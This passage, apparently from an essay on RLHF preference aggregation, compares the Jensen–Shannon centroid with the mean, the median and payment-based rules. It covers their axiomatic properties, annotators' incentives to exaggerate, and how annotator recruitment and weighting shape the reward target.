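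Arrow's theorem sets a more general limit on rules that accept any set of individual rankings, respect unanimity and rank each pair using only people's preferences on that pair. If such a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, it must be a dictatorship. The centroid respects unanimity, pools each pair separately and has no dictator, so its targets can't always form a consistent ranking, as the example of three groups with circular preferences showed.

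Training may also reverse a unanimous preference that the centroid preserves. Ge and colleagues study reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that training with any of a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can violate both axioms. The same weights determine every score, so fitting many disputed comparisons can reverse a preference that everyone shares. The centroid doesn't obviously prevent this, because its target on a unanimous pair is the same as the mean's.

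A Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for every response does satisfy Pareto optimality, but real reward models have to share parameters across responses. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that later work showed the failure also occurs in models that aren't weighted sums. They concede that unanimity is rare in practice but regard it as the strongest possible sign of consensus. Ge and colleagues design a rule that satisfies both axioms for weighted-sum models, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than the Bradley–Terry model does. Both methods change how the developer derives the reward from the comparisons, which a rule for pooling one pair at a time can't do.

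### Whether exaggeration pays

All these rules assume that annotators answer truthfully. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda-like training can reward misreporting. In the example with 13 and seven annotators, B came first under the linear pool. If two of A's 13 supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average target falls from 0.675 to 0.625, below A's 0.65, so A comes first.

Under the centroid, A's supporters don't need this lie, but annotators who state probabilities can gain by misstating them. Suppose each annotator wants the target as close as possible to her own distribution. Raising her stated probability for A always raises the centroid's probability for A, because it raises the log odds at her midpoint. So she can gain by exaggerating unless the target already matches her view or her answer is as extreme as possible.

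A majority that exaggerates together can gain more under the Jensen–Shannon centroid than under the mean. If seven annotators truly give A a probability of 0.8 and three give it 0.2, the centroid of their true preferences is 0.63. It falls to 0.56 if the three claim to be certain, and rises to 0.87 if the seven do, which overshoots the 0.8 they want. If each of the seven states 0.96 instead, the centroid is 0.80. Under the mean, even a claim of certainty by the seven would bring the target only to 0.76.

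One annotator acting alone can move the centroid less than a coordinated group can. If nine annotators give A a probability of 0.7 and the tenth believes it is 0.4, she can lower the centroid from 0.67 to 0.63 by claiming 0, about as much as she could lower the mean. On a panel of 100, her effect would be roughly a tenth as large. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a relaxed standard that allows labelers a limited incentive to misreport. Large panels could help the centroid meet such a standard for individuals, but not for groups that coordinate. Collecting hard votes prevents this kind of exaggeration but hides how sure people are.

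The median also resists exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. In the panel of seven and three, the median is 0.80 whatever the three report, so they can't distort the target by exaggerating, but they also have no influence on it.

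Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use payments instead. Their rule chooses the target with the smallest summed distance to the annotators' stated distributions, then charges each annotator for the harm that her answer does to the others:

charge = others' summed distance to the target − smallest sum they could have had without her

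An annotator wants to minimize her own distance from the target plus this charge. The charge's last term doesn't depend on her answer, so she only needs to minimize everyone's summed distance from the target, with hers measured from her true distribution and the others' from the distributions they state. The rule minimizes this sum if she tells the truth, so she can't gain by lying, whatever the others report.

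Park and colleagues don't mention the JS divergence, but their argument works for any measure of distance, so truth-telling should also be the best strategy under the centroid. The charges would be uneven, though. On the loan question, if all ten annotators are certain and truthful, each B voter would pay 0.052 units of divergence, about five times the 0.010 that each A voter would pay, simply because B is the less common view. That might be tolerable for a question of fact, but in a dispute about values it amounts to penalizing people for being in the minority.

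The scheme also assumes that annotators care about the target and would weigh its closeness to their own preferences against money. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or that AI companies could build them into what they pay annotators. Neither method would do much about a careless rater who doesn't mind what the target is.

### Who is on the panel and who sets the weights

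Even a truthful panel shows only what its members think, and Coyne argues that developers are often unclear about why those views should count. In his account, annotators may extend the designers' own judgements to more cases, provide evidence about facts or community views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

How to treat a dissenting vote depends on the annotators' role. If annotators are extending the designers' judgements, the designers can reasonably discount disagreement as noise. If they are providing evidence about community views, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. If they have authority, the developer needs a fair procedure for resolving it. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual starting point, especially when people who lose one vote have other chances to win. This defence of majority rule fails for the annotator who objects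 to slurs if her group loses every such vote.

Recruitment can remove dissent before pooling begins. Coyne describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75 per cent agreement with the researchers' judgements as a soft cut-off for applicants. Anthropic's researchers did not filter annotators by agreement in a 2022 project, though they banned a few for very poor work.

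Screening annotators for agreement can shrink a minority's share before the centroid shrinks it further. Suppose 30 per cent of the public prefers B, and the screening removes half of them and nobody else. B's share of the votes falls to 18 per cent, and the centroid then reduces it to less than 4 per cent. Conitzer and colleagues suggest representing the people a system affects by borrowing methods from citizens' assemblies, which select members to reflect a whole population, or by letting those people elect representatives.

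Weights can correct an unrepresentative panel, but the centroid is very sensitive to them. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the panel and 20 per cent of the users, and always votes against everyone else. Doubling its weight to match its share of users raises its share of the mean from 0.10 to 0.20, but raises its share of the centroid about thirtyfold, from 0.002 to 0.059. Whoever sets the weights largely decides whether a small group has any noticeable effect. Conitzer and colleagues observe that equal weights are standard in democracies, but that developers might have reasons not to use them, for instance if some evaluators are more experienced or influence one another.

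A developer could also adjust the weights to offset the centroid's underweighting of minorities. Giving a 30 per cent minority a weight of 37.7 per cent makes its share of the centroid 30 per cent, but the linear pool gives the same result without any adjustment.

Coyne warns that a company may present its system as reflecting the judgement of experts or the public while its own staff keep control of the process. Responsibility for harm may then appear to shift away from the company. Calling a pooled target a "consensus" carries the same risk. The term is easiest to defend when the annotators nearly agree, in which case the mean gives almost the same target. When they disagree about values, it is more accurate to call the centroid the target with the smallest average JS divergence from the preferences of the annotators the company chose, using weights the company set.
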